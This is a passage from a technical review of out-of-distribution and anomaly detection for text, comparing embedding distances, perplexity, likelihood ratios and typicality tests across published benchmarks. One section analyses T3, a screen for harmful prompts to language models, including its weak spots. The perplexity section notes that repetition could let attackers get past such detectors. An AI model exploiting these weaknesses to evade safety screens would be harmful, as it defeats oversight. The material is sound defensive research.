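so tokens that point in the direction of $w$ count for more, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much more. Take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The two tokens of a normal text have products with $w$ of 2 and −2 and get weights of 98% and 2%, for a weighted average of about 1.93. Both tokens of a foreign text have a product of 0, so their average is 0. The difference that the mean had erased is back.

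The detector does this with many vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$. For each one it computes the same weighted average over all training tokens, and it adds up the squared differences:

$$d^2(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big(w_j \cdot \bar{t}_j - w_j \cdot \mu_j\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{t}_j$ is the text's average under $w_j$ and $\mu_j$ that of the training data. With $\beta = 0$ all tokens count equally, and if $M$ equals the size of the embedding, the formula reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Training adjusts the vectors to make this distance small on normal texts, with a penalty that stops them from shrinking to zero. It needs no anomalies, although AP-OOD can use some if they are available.

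Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They set the threshold to accept 95% of normal articles and counted how many foreign texts also passed:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles accepted | Average over four foreign collections |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD (a small neural network) | 74.2% | 27.8% |
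| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 4.7% |

The first column is more striking because a detector recognised news from another publisher, a background shift that the two standard distances almost entirely missed.

The gains were much smaller for a model that translates English into French. Across eight foreign collections, AP-OOD accepted 75.3% of the inputs on average, compared with 80.5% for Mahalanobis distance. The gains may be smaller because the translation model receives single sentences, so the mean is taken over fewer tokens and loses less information. AP-OOD takes longer to run than Mahalanobis distance but much less time than computing the embeddings.

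### What fine-tuning does to the embeddings

The embeddings themselves depend on how the model was trained. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large and varied body of text, and fine-tune it on labelled examples of their own task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, compared RoBERTa's embeddings before and after this step. They used four pairs of datasets with a background shift, such as two collections of film reviews, and four with a semantic shift, such as unseen news categories. The average AUROCs were:

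| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, pretrained | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72.3% | 88.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 89.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.5% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning thus makes it easier to detect text on new topics but harder to detect text from new sources. To find out why, Chen and colleagues saved copies of a model while it learned to classify the sentiment of short film reviews. They tested how well its embeddings could be used to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, neither of which has any bearing on sentiment. Both became harder to predict as training went on, and the AUROC for detecting reviews from the other collection also fell.

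Length was an unusually strong clue in that test. The short reviews averaged 19 tokens and the foreign ones 230, so counting words would have separated most of them. The pretrained embeddings' 93% may therefore overstate how well they detect other changes of source, many of which produce no such obvious difference.

Uppaal, Hu and Li also warned about fine-tuning in 2023. According to Ganguly and colleagues, they found that pretrained models group texts into clean clusters by domain, and that fine-tuning breaks up these clusters, leaving gaps where texts from other domains can go undetected.

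Chen and colleagues tried training methods that preserve more of the pretrained features. The most effective one reduced the share of background-shifted texts that the detector missed from 81% to 60%, compared with 30% when using the original pretrained model, but it made detection of semantic shifts worse. Their detector, GNOME, combines the distances from the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Its average miss rate for out-of-distribution texts was 8 percentage points lower than that of the best earlier method, but it has to run two models on every text.

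### Simple and deep detectors

An operator who has no classifier to protect can take embeddings from any model and run any detector on them. Xiao and Fan combined 33 kinds of embedding with ten detectors and tested them on twelve anomaly detection tasks. Seven of the detectors were simple and three were based on neural networks. The embeddings ranged from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, to those from language models with 8 billion parameters.

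They conclude that the neural detectors have no advantage when the embeddings come from large language models. The evidence depends on how one averages:

| Detector | AUROC with the best embedding for each task | AUROC averaged over all embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| One-class support vector machine | 89.7% | 74.7% |
| Autoencoder (neural) | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Deep SVDD (neural) | 85.0% | 70.1% |

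An autoencoder compresses an embedding and tries to reconstruct it, and a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data. Xiao and Fan base their conclusion on the first column, but those scores assume that someone has chosen the best embedding using the test results. In the second column, the autoencoder has the best score by a small margin. The top detectors have similar scores in both columns, so choosing a simple one lowers the score only slightly.

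The choice of embedding matters more. Nearest neighbours averaged 67.6% with GloVe and 69.8% with BERT, well below its results with the best embedding for each task. No single embedding was best on every task. Embeddings taken from the final token usually did better than the mean over all tokens, which is consistent with the argument against mean pooling.

Performance also depends on the kind of anomaly. Nearest neighbours averaged between 84% and 95%, depending on the category, when the normal texts were encyclopedia entries of one category and the anomalies came from others. It averaged 57% at detecting negative film reviews among positive ones, presumably because sentiment occupies far fewer of an embedding's directions than topic does.

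Xiao and Fan gave the language model Mistral-7B 100 normal examples and prompted it to rate new texts for abnormality. It scored 73% on the film reviews, compared with 55% for nearest neighbours on a related model's embeddings. But over all twelve tasks it averaged 56%, compared with 79% for nearest neighbours.

### Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues screen prompts for a large language model with T3, a method that uses more than a single distance. They fit the detector only to acceptable prompts and treat anything unusual as a possible threat, so they don't need a list of known attacks.

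It starts with about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly instructions written to train chatbots, and embeds them with three different models. In each embedding space it draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. It also draws a ball around every new prompt, which reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other *new* prompts. Four measures follow:

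- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density reflects how many reference balls contain the new prompt.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any reference prompt at all, and 0 otherwise.

Some of these measures have predictable averages for safe prompts. Suppose $n$ new prompts come from the same distribution as the reference set. A given reference prompt is then as likely as any of the other $n - 1$ new prompts to be among the $k$ closest to a new prompt, so recall averages $k/n$, whatever the distribution. T3 uses three embedding models, which give twelve numbers per prompt. It fits a simple statistical model to the numbers from safe prompts and gives a new prompt a high score if its twelve numbers are unlikely under that model.

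The version with a one-class support vector machine gave these results, among others:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Missed when 95% of safe prompts pass |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 96.8% | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful instructions) | 81.0% | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful instructions) | 75.9% | 68.0% |
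| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the last column as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures fit the reverse definition, which is the one used here. For example, in one test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, they report a rate of 22.17%. That equals 133 out of 600, but no whole number of prompts out of 1,500 gives that rate.

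The detector averaged 98% over six collections of toxic text, but only 76% over six collections of harmful or attacking prompts. A difference in source could explain much of this gap. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant, while the toxic ones were mostly social media posts and comments. A detector that had learned only to tell a tweet from an instruction would score well on the toxic collections, but it would also flag harmless tweets. The harmful requests look more like the safe texts, so this ability would help less with them.

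The same doubt applies to T3's 99.8% on harmful texts about human resources. Those texts were compared with general instructions, so the result doesn't show whether T3 would let through harmless texts about human resources.

The source of the texts can't fully explain T3's results. Nearest-neighbour distance, applied to one of the three embeddings, reached only 77% to 84% on the same toxic collections, so T3 does improve on a plain distance. But when Ganguly and colleagues tried larger embedding models, T3's miss rate on OffensEval rose from 2% to about 40%, which suggests the best results depend heavily on the choice of embeddings.

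Ganguly and colleagues did keep the source fixed in one test, using the preferred answers from a set of chatbot conversations as normal texts and the rejected answers as anomalies. Every method they tried, including T3, scored about 50%. They blame the data, in which the "safe" answers contained plenty of profanity and paired answers sometimes differed by a single word. That is a fair objection, and the test is too hard to settle the matter. A better control would compare harmful and harmless tweets.

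The results for plain Mahalanobis distance fit poorly with the idea behind T3, which is Ganguly and colleagues' argument that attacks must deviate from ordinary language. On AdvBench, BeaverTails and MaliciousInstruct, its AUROC was between 22% and 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. By that measure, the harmful requests were more typical than the safe ones. A short, plain request for something harmful need not deviate from ordinary language.

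T3 probably overcomes this on AdvBench partly because of how it draws the balls around new prompts. If a test contains hundreds of similar attacks, each has others close to it, so its ball is small and contains few safe prompts. A lone attack among thousands of ordinary prompts would get a larger ball and could look much more normal. Recall and coverage depend on these balls, and removing both raised T3's error rate from under 2% to between 21% and 35% in a separate comparison on four test sets.

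A screening tool also has to let through harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and the OR-Bench dataset tests this. T3 had an AUROC of 93.4% on it and missed 25% of the harmful prompts when 95% of the harmless ones passed. At the same pass rate, DuoGuard, a small model trained to recognise harmful text, missed 44%, though its AUROC was nearly the same at 93.1%. Llama Guard, a similar model from Meta, had a lower AUROC of 89.1% but missed only 15% at that pass rate.

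For this test, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts, so the result shows that the method can learn to accept borderline requests when it has thousands of examples of them. A detector fitted to everyday instructions might well flag the same requests as unusual, and this test provides little evidence either way.

T3 added little to the running time. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and had it check the output about every 20 tokens while the model was still writing. On one H200 graphics processor, this raised the time to answer 500 prompts from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds, or 1.5%. With 5,000 prompts the increase was 6%. The model that wrote the answers had 125 million parameters, about a fifth as many as one of T3's three embedding models, so the relative slowdown should be smaller with a model of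 ordinary size. When T3 checked finished answers instead, a batch of 64 took about 0.15 seconds, or a little over 2 milliseconds per answer.

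## Detectors that ask how probable a text is

A language model trained on film reviews will usually give a film review a higher probability than a string of random words. Some detectors use this by fitting a language model to normal texts and flagging any new text whose probability is too low. They need no labels, and because the model has to predict every word, they can react to changes of background that do not affect a classifier's confidence.

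### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is the product

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the film model reads two five-token sentences that differ only in the last word, with these invented probabilities:

| Sentence | The | film | was | very | Last word | Product |
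|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was very good" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "The film was very taxable" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The product works here because both sentences have the same length. In general it penalises long texts, since every extra token multiplies it by a number below one. If each token of an ordinary review has a probability of about 1 in 30, a 20-token review has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ and a 230-token review about 10⁻³⁴⁰. Twenty random words, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, have a combined probability of 10⁻⁸⁰, so the long review would look far more anomalous than the gibberish.

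Perplexity removes this effect by averaging the log-probability over the tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right) = p(x)^{-1/T}.$$

The two sentences have perplexities of 7 and 51. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens. Both ordinary reviews now score 30 and the gibberish scores 10,000. (*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* prints the formula without the minus sign, which gives the reciprocal.)

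That paper tested raw probability and perplexity with IMDB reviews as normal texts and short review sentences from another collection as foreign ones. Raw probability had an AUROC near 0% because the foreign texts were so much shorter. Perplexity, which corrects for length, reached 96.9%.

The paper fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the normal texts of each pair of datasets and compared its perplexity with a classifier's softmax confidence. Some of the AUROCs were:

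| Normal texts | Foreign texts | Perplexity | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Business reviews | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| Sentence pairs from image captions | Sentence pairs from many genres | 96.7% | 75.6% |
| Sentence pairs from fiction | Sentence pairs from telephone calls | 92.3% | 51.0% |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| Four encyclopedia categories | Ten other categories | 75.4% | 88.8% |

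The top three rows are background shifts between collections of ordinary text from different sources or genres. Perplexity did better than a classifier's confidence in 31 of the paper's 32 comparisons of this kind, because background features cancel out of the confidence but count in full towards perplexity. Perplexity usually did worse when the background shift came from artificial changes, such as appended phrases or spelling errors. It also did worse on the semantic shifts in the bottom two rows, probably because it averages the few words that reveal a new topic with all the others.

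### Improbable text and foreign text

Low probability is an unreliable sign that a text is out-of-distribution, because out-of-distribution texts can be very predictable. Repetitive texts are the clearest case. A language model bases each prediction on all the preceding text, and ordinary writing repeats names, technical terms and set phrases. During training, the model therefore learns to raise the probability of a phrase that has already occurred. After three copies of a phrase in a row, a fourth is the most likely continuation.

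Repetition can give a text a low perplexity even when the repeated phrase is improbable. Suppose a phrase appears ten times in a row, and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1 in 100 in the first copy, 1 in 4 in the second, and 90% from then on. The perplexity of the whole text is about 2, far below the 30 of an ordinary review, because the eight predictable copies bring down the average. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* reports that perplexity did worse than guessing on three sets of highly repetitive sentence pairs, and warns that attackers could use repetition to get past such a detector.

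Normal texts can also be improbable. A review of an obscure silent film may contain a dozen names absent from the model's training data, and each raises the perplexity. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, the average dog breed is 100 times rarer than the average cat breed. A model that has learned each breed's frequency will then score dogs as much more anomalous than cats, which doesn't help someone looking for other animals. A coarser model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would do better, but its designer has to know in advance which differences matter.

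### What probability alone leaves out

Li and colleagues trace these errors to a missing quantity. An operator wants to know how likely it is that a text is foreign. By Bayes' rule, the odds are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ among normal texts. A model of normal texts supplies only the denominator, and the numerator could be anything.

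Their example uses single numbers instead of texts. Normal values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Compare the values −1 and 1:

| Value | Density among normal values | Density among foreign values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.242 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |

The normal density is the same for both values, so a detector that uses only this density gives them the same score, even though the value 1 is 55 times as suspicious. Over all values, the density has an AUROC of 86% and the ratio has 92%.

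Li and colleagues add that a worse model of the normal data can be a better detector here. Wrongly centring the model on −5 makes the density fall steadily from left to right over nearly all the data and raises the AUROC to 92%. They conclude that modelling normal data well and detecting foreign data are different goals.

The wrong model does better only because its error happens to point away from the anomalies. If the foreign values had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be 8%, while the correct model would still get 86%. If anomalies were equally likely to come from either side, ranking by the correct density would be the best possible method. So the example gives an operator who knows nothing about the anomalies no reason to prefer a bad model, but it does show how much knowing something about them could help.

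They also object that a density changes with the units of the data. This objection applies more to images than to text, because the probability of a string of tokens has no units. But perplexity does depend on how the model splits text into tokens, because it averages over them.

### Comparing two models

A second model can estimate the missing quantity, $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the ratio between $p(x)$ and $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is the best possible score when both are correct. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* that using $p(x)$ alone amounts to assuming that anomalies come from a uniform distribution, like random characters. Real anomalies are mostly meaningful text, so almost any language model should estimate their probability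 better than a uniform distribution does.

An earlier version of the idea came from work on DNA. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tried to detect classes discovered after 2016. Probability alone reached an AUROC of only 62.6%. The probability depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor indicator of whether the class is new.

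Ren and colleagues therefore trained a background model on copies of the same sequences in which they had replaced some of the letters at random, usually 10% to 20%. This destroys the characteristic patterns but roughly preserves the overall statistics. If a sequence consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$ that are independent, then

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)},$$

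where $\theta$ is the ordinary model and $\theta_0$ the background model. Both models predict the background about equally well, so the first term is close to zero and only the semantic part remains. A low value suggests an anomaly.

The ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers and 52.5% for Mahalanobis distance. When a model trained on pictures of clothing was used to detect handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from 9% to 99%. Ren and colleagues chose the background model's settings using other foreign data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the method was tuned with some information about what anomalies look like. They didn't test it on text, where it would probably lose some of perplexity's advantage on background shifts because it is designed to cancel the background.

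Zhang and colleagues use a second model that many operators already have. They fine-tune a large language model on normal texts and compare it with the pretrained model they started from:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

A high value suggests an anomaly, because fine-tuning has made the text less probable, or at least has helped less than it does with normal texts. Suppose the detector reads the silent-film review and a tax form, with these invented perplexities:

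| | Silent-film review | Tax form |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, fine-tuned model | 30 | 12 |
| Perplexity, pretrained model | 45 | 8 |
| Ratio $S$, per token | 0.67 | 1.5 |

The fine-tuned model gives the review a higher perplexity than the tax form, because tax forms are full of stock phrases. The ratio corrects this because the rare names are hard for both models, while fine-tuning on film reviews made the review easier to predict and the tax form harder.

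Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with the similar Mistral 7B. They compared it with the raw probability of the text. The AUROCs for the smaller Llama were:

| Normal texts | Foreign texts | Raw probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review sentences | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 75.5% | 100.0% |
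| Requests to an assistant (ROSTD) | Out-of-scope requests | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| Requests of five types (SNIPS) | Requests of two other types | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Requests of 150 types (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope requests | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Legitimate emails (Enron) | Spam | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| Legitimate emails (LingSpam) | Spam | 55.2% | 96.7% |
| Legitimate emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 96.4% | 96.0% |
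| Legitimate text messages (SMS) | Spam | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The contrast in the top row is weak evidence about perplexity, because Zhang and colleagues didn't divide by length. An AUROC of 0.8% would become 99.2% if the detector flagged the *most* probable texts, so length alone must separate the posts from the short sentences almost perfectly. Length may also help the ratio, which multiplies over all tokens too and so grows more extreme in long texts. The newsgroup tests are also easy, since distances between embeddings from a pretrained RoBERTa scored 99% or more on them.

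The tests on requests are harder because normal and foreign texts come from the same domain. The ratio outperformed every other method that used no labels, but on CLINC150 it did clearly worse than a Mahalanobis detector that used labels for the 150 request types and reached 98.2%. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one class correctly, the ratio misclassified 38% of the other class, compared with 9% for the Mahalanobis detector.

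### What the second model has to cover

The ratio works only if anomalies are more probable, relative to normal texts, under the second model than under the fine-tuned model. A pretrained language model should meet this condition for most coherent writing, but the ratio fails for anomalies that are improbable under both models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result on text messages to deliberate misspellings, which spammers use to get past filters and which make the messages unlike the natural language that the pretrained model represents. Both models assign the messages low probability, so dividing one probability by the other cancels the signal that raw probability picks up. The SpamAssassin emails contain technical headers, which are also unlike ordinary prose. Length may have contributed to the result on text messages, since spam messages tend to be longer than personal ones and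 raw probability falls as a text gets longer.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC on text messages rose from 86.6% to 100.0%. This confirms the diagnosis, but the method now requires training on examples of the anomalies. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reached 99.7% with the same examples.

The ratio also did badly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems. They treated competition mathematics problems as normal and general reading questions as foreign, and the ratio for the question had an AUROC of 21%. They suggest that short questions carry too little information. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but 21% means that the score ranked most pairs of normal and foreign questions the wrong way round. Another possible reason is that developers often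 fine-tune such models to predict only the answers, which need not make the questions more probable.

Their solution is to let the model answer and then score the answer. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated that 60% of the states had them and answered 30. Scoring the answer alone raised the AUROC to 64%, and scoring it given the question raised it to 74%. For a model fine-tuned on law and tested with the same foreign questions, the corresponding AUROCs were 91% and 39%. The best variant therefore depends on the model, and an operator without foreign examples can't tell which one to use.

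### Flagging text that is too probable

Typicality tests need only one model and flag texts whose probability is unusually high or unusually low. An unusually high probability can be a warning sign because the most probable outcome can be one that practically never occurs. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100, so a run of 100 heads would be strong evidence that someone had switched the coin. Similarly, a text that repeats one phrase is suspicious even though a model can assign it a high probability.

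Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of $M$ inputs. It raises an alarm if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. To set $\epsilon$, they drew many random batches from normal data that they had kept out of training, and measured how far the averages strayed from $H$.

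Their experiments used only images. One model, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned pictures of house numbers a higher probability than its own training data, so a detector that looks only for low probability would miss them. The typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and every batch of ten, compared with 1% of normal batches.

The test fails when foreign inputs get probabilities in the same range as normal ones. In one case, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same probabilities as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. Nalisnick and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of using the model's probabilities. Another model could separate the same two sets easily, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the data.

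For text, the same test could use perplexity with both a lower and an upper threshold. That should catch a text made entirely of repeated phrases. It wouldn't catch a text that is half gibberish, with a perplexity of 225, and half repetition, with a perplexity of 4, measured by tokens. The overall perplexity is the geometric mean of the two, which is 30, the same as the ordinary review's. Batches help only if the anomalies are in the same batch. One odd text among nine ordinary ones moves the average a tenth as much as ten odd texts would.

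Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what one measures. For example, points with hundreds of coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, nearly always lie at about the same distance from the origin. The origin is therefore highly atypical by distance, but it is typical by the average of its coordinates, because that average is nearly always close to 0 for such points. A point whose coordinates are all 1 has a typical distance but a very atypical average. Whoever builds a detector has to choose the measure, and the right choice depends on the anomalies it is meant to find.

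### Whether stronger language models help

A model that predicts better isn't always a better detector. Li and colleagues trained image models of various sizes on photographs of faces and used their probabilities to detect other photographs. As the models got better at predicting faces, the AUROC rose at first and then fell.

On text, larger models have improved the ratio's results, up to a point. In an earlier comparison with GPT-2, the ratio did worse than a method based on contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell similar texts from dissimilar ones. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the ratio beat that method on all three sets of requests. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the ratio's score on CLINC150 (91.7% to 91.5%) and lowered it on text messages from 86.6% to 81.0%.

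Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and much stronger models now exist. Longer texts will still get lower raw probabilities from the newer models, because the probabilities of the individual tokens are multiplied together. The evidence on repetition comes from GPT-2, but a detector built on a stronger model may well be more likely to miss repetitive text, since the model should pick up a repeated phrase sooner and give the next copy a higher probability.

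## How detection weakens as the difference shrinks

A detector that catches nearly every tax form sent to the film classifier may do little better than guessing on lightly edited film reviews. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because no detector can separate two sources that mostly produce the same texts. But in many of the failures below, the texts were easy to tell apart and the detector measured the wrong thing.

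### Confidence and perplexity on fourteen pairs

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares confidence and perplexity on 14 pairs of datasets, two with a semantic shift and twelve with a background shift. The confidence scores came from RoBERTa and the perplexity scores from GPT-2, a model of about the same size. On the background shifts, the AUROC ranged from 68% to 99% for perplexity and from 45% to 86% for confidence. The gap was widest for a classifier trained on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, and tested on Yelp business reviews, where perplexity reached 98.7% and confidence 57.5%. With thresholds that caught 95% of the Yelp reviews, perplexity wrongly flagged 5% of the film sentences and confidence 83%.

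These collections differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also ran tests in which they controlled the size of the shift. In the simulation described earlier, where confidence can't reveal any background shift, a detector that knew the true density of the normal points caught large background shifts but struggled with small ones, where the normal and shifted distributions still mostly overlapped. On semantic shifts, the confidence detector usually did better, and both detectors improved from chance to nearly perfect as more of the semantic features changed.

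They then tried this with real text, appending 25 to 200 words of unrelated prose to film-review sentences. The normal sentences got encyclopedia text and the foreign ones got online comments. Perplexity separated the two better as more words were added, while confidence responded less. To create a semantic shift, they started with a classifier that knew 40 categories of HuffPost news and moved categories from known to unknown, ten at a time. Confidence got better at flagging the unknown headlines as more categories moved. This may be because a headline from a missing category usually resembles at least one of 40 known categories, but is less likely to resemble one of ten.

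### Small edits

The hardest tests in the paper use challenge sets, which are collections written to expose a model's weak points. Most of them alter or imitate the sentence pairs in MNLI. The oracle is again the one that counts words:

| Foreign texts | Confidence | Perplexity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | 60.5% | 44.5% | 99.9% |
| "and true is true" added to the second sentence | 61.7% | 42.4% | 99.8% |
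| "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | 51.6% | 19.6% | 100.0% |
| Spelling errors in one word | 57.7% | 43.9% | 98.4% |
| Pairs that differ by an antonym | 55.3% | 4.5% | 97.3% |
| Pairs that require arithmetic | 75.8% | 27.5% | 99.7% |
| Pairs built from templates (HANS) | 55.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| IMDB reviews edited to reverse the sentiment | 63.7% | 53.5% | 77.5% |

Both detectors performed close to chance on the two short phrases. The perplexity detector scored slightly below 50%, presumably because the added words are common and slightly lowered the average.

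The 4.5% on antonym pairs means that perplexity separates them well, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector assumes. The second sentence repeats most of the first, which makes the pair very predictable, so a detector that flagged unusually *low* perplexity would have scored 95.5%. The operator would have to know this in advance or set thresholds for both high and low perplexity.

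In the HANS pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The pairs are built from templates that produce sentences unlike those in MNLI, so perplexity caught nearly all of them. The classifier had learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, so it was confident about these pairs and its confidence scores barely helped detect them.

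Even the oracle was poor at separating the edited film reviews from ordinary ones. When each detector's threshold was set to catch 95% of the edited reviews, the oracle also flagged 69% of ordinary reviews, the confidence detector 83% and the perplexity detector 93%.

### Eight detectors on near and far text

Baran and colleagues tested eight detectors that an operator can add to a finished classifier. Four of them appear in earlier sections: softmax confidence, energy, gradient norms and nearest neighbours. Of the others, ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network, DICE drops part of the last layer's weights, KL-Matching compares a text's label probabilities with the average for each label, and ViM combines the embedding with the logits. The classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on headlines from seven HuffPost categories. Nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC on every foreign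 collection:

| Foreign texts | Confidence | Energy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from other categories (near) | 74.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Tweets on similar topics (near) | 74.8% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Film-review sentences (far) | 84.2% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Business reviews (far) | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Film reviews (far) | 96.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Other languages | 95.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
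| Random words from the seven known categories | 59.0% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Random words from the other categories | 80.5% | 84.9% | 88.7% |

Performance falls more quickly than the AUROCs show. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one class correctly, the nearest-neighbour method misclassified 0.2% of the other class for film reviews, 34% for tweets and 74% for headlines from other categories.

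Baran and colleagues made the random-word headlines by shuffling words among all the headlines in a category. The results are gibberish with the right vocabulary, and the best detector reached only 67.6% on them. They conclude that the classifier still behaves much like a model that ignores word order. None of the eight detectors uses a language model's probabilities, which depend heavily on word order and would probably have exposed the gibberish.

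The same study also used newsgroup posts about computers, politics and sports, treating one field as normal text and another as foreign. ViM scored 97% to 99%, and confidence scored 90% to 96%. In Balachandran's later test on newsgroup posts, where the group left out was about Mac hardware, every detector fitted only to normal posts scored 60% or less.

Baran and colleagues repeated some of the 2021 pairs and got quite different results for softmax confidence. They report 75.7% for SST-2 against Yelp, where the 2021 study reported 57.5%, and their figures for the other five pairs of review collections are 3 to 18 points higher. Both studies used the same size of RoBERTa, and the classifiers were almost equally accurate on SST-2, at 93.9% and 93.8%. But the 2021 classifier went through its training data three times, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes and stopped when the results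 on separate validation texts no longer improved. The two studies also used different test texts. A detector's score can evidently depend on choices that leave accuracy unchanged, so a gap of a few points between papers means little.

### Results with newer models

RoBERTa and GPT-2 both date from 2019. The newer embeddings tested by Xiao and Fan come from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from OpenAI. The table gives the highest AUROC that any combination of embedding and detector reached, along with the average for nearest neighbours over all 33 embeddings:

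| Normal texts | Anomalous texts | Best combination | Nearest neighbours, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries of one category | Entries of four other categories | 97.9–99.9% | 84–95% |
| Emails from two Enron accounts | Emails from accounts with only one email | 99.2% | 78.9% |
| Positive film-review sentences (SST-2) | Negative ones | 85.2% | 68.9% |
| Psychology abstracts | Abstracts from six other sciences | 80.9% | 56.1% |
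| Posts from 19 newsgroups | Posts offering things for sale | 74.6% | 59.4% |
| Positive film reviews (IMDB) | Negative ones | 73.4% | 56.8% |

The last three rows stay below 81% even when the best of 330 combinations is picked after the test. The items for sale may be hard to detect because people sell the same computers and cars that other newsgroups discuss. The result for psychology abstracts is more surprising, because a reader could tell most of them from civil engineering abstracts at a glance. How similar texts seem to a person is therefore only a rough guide to how well a detector can separate them.

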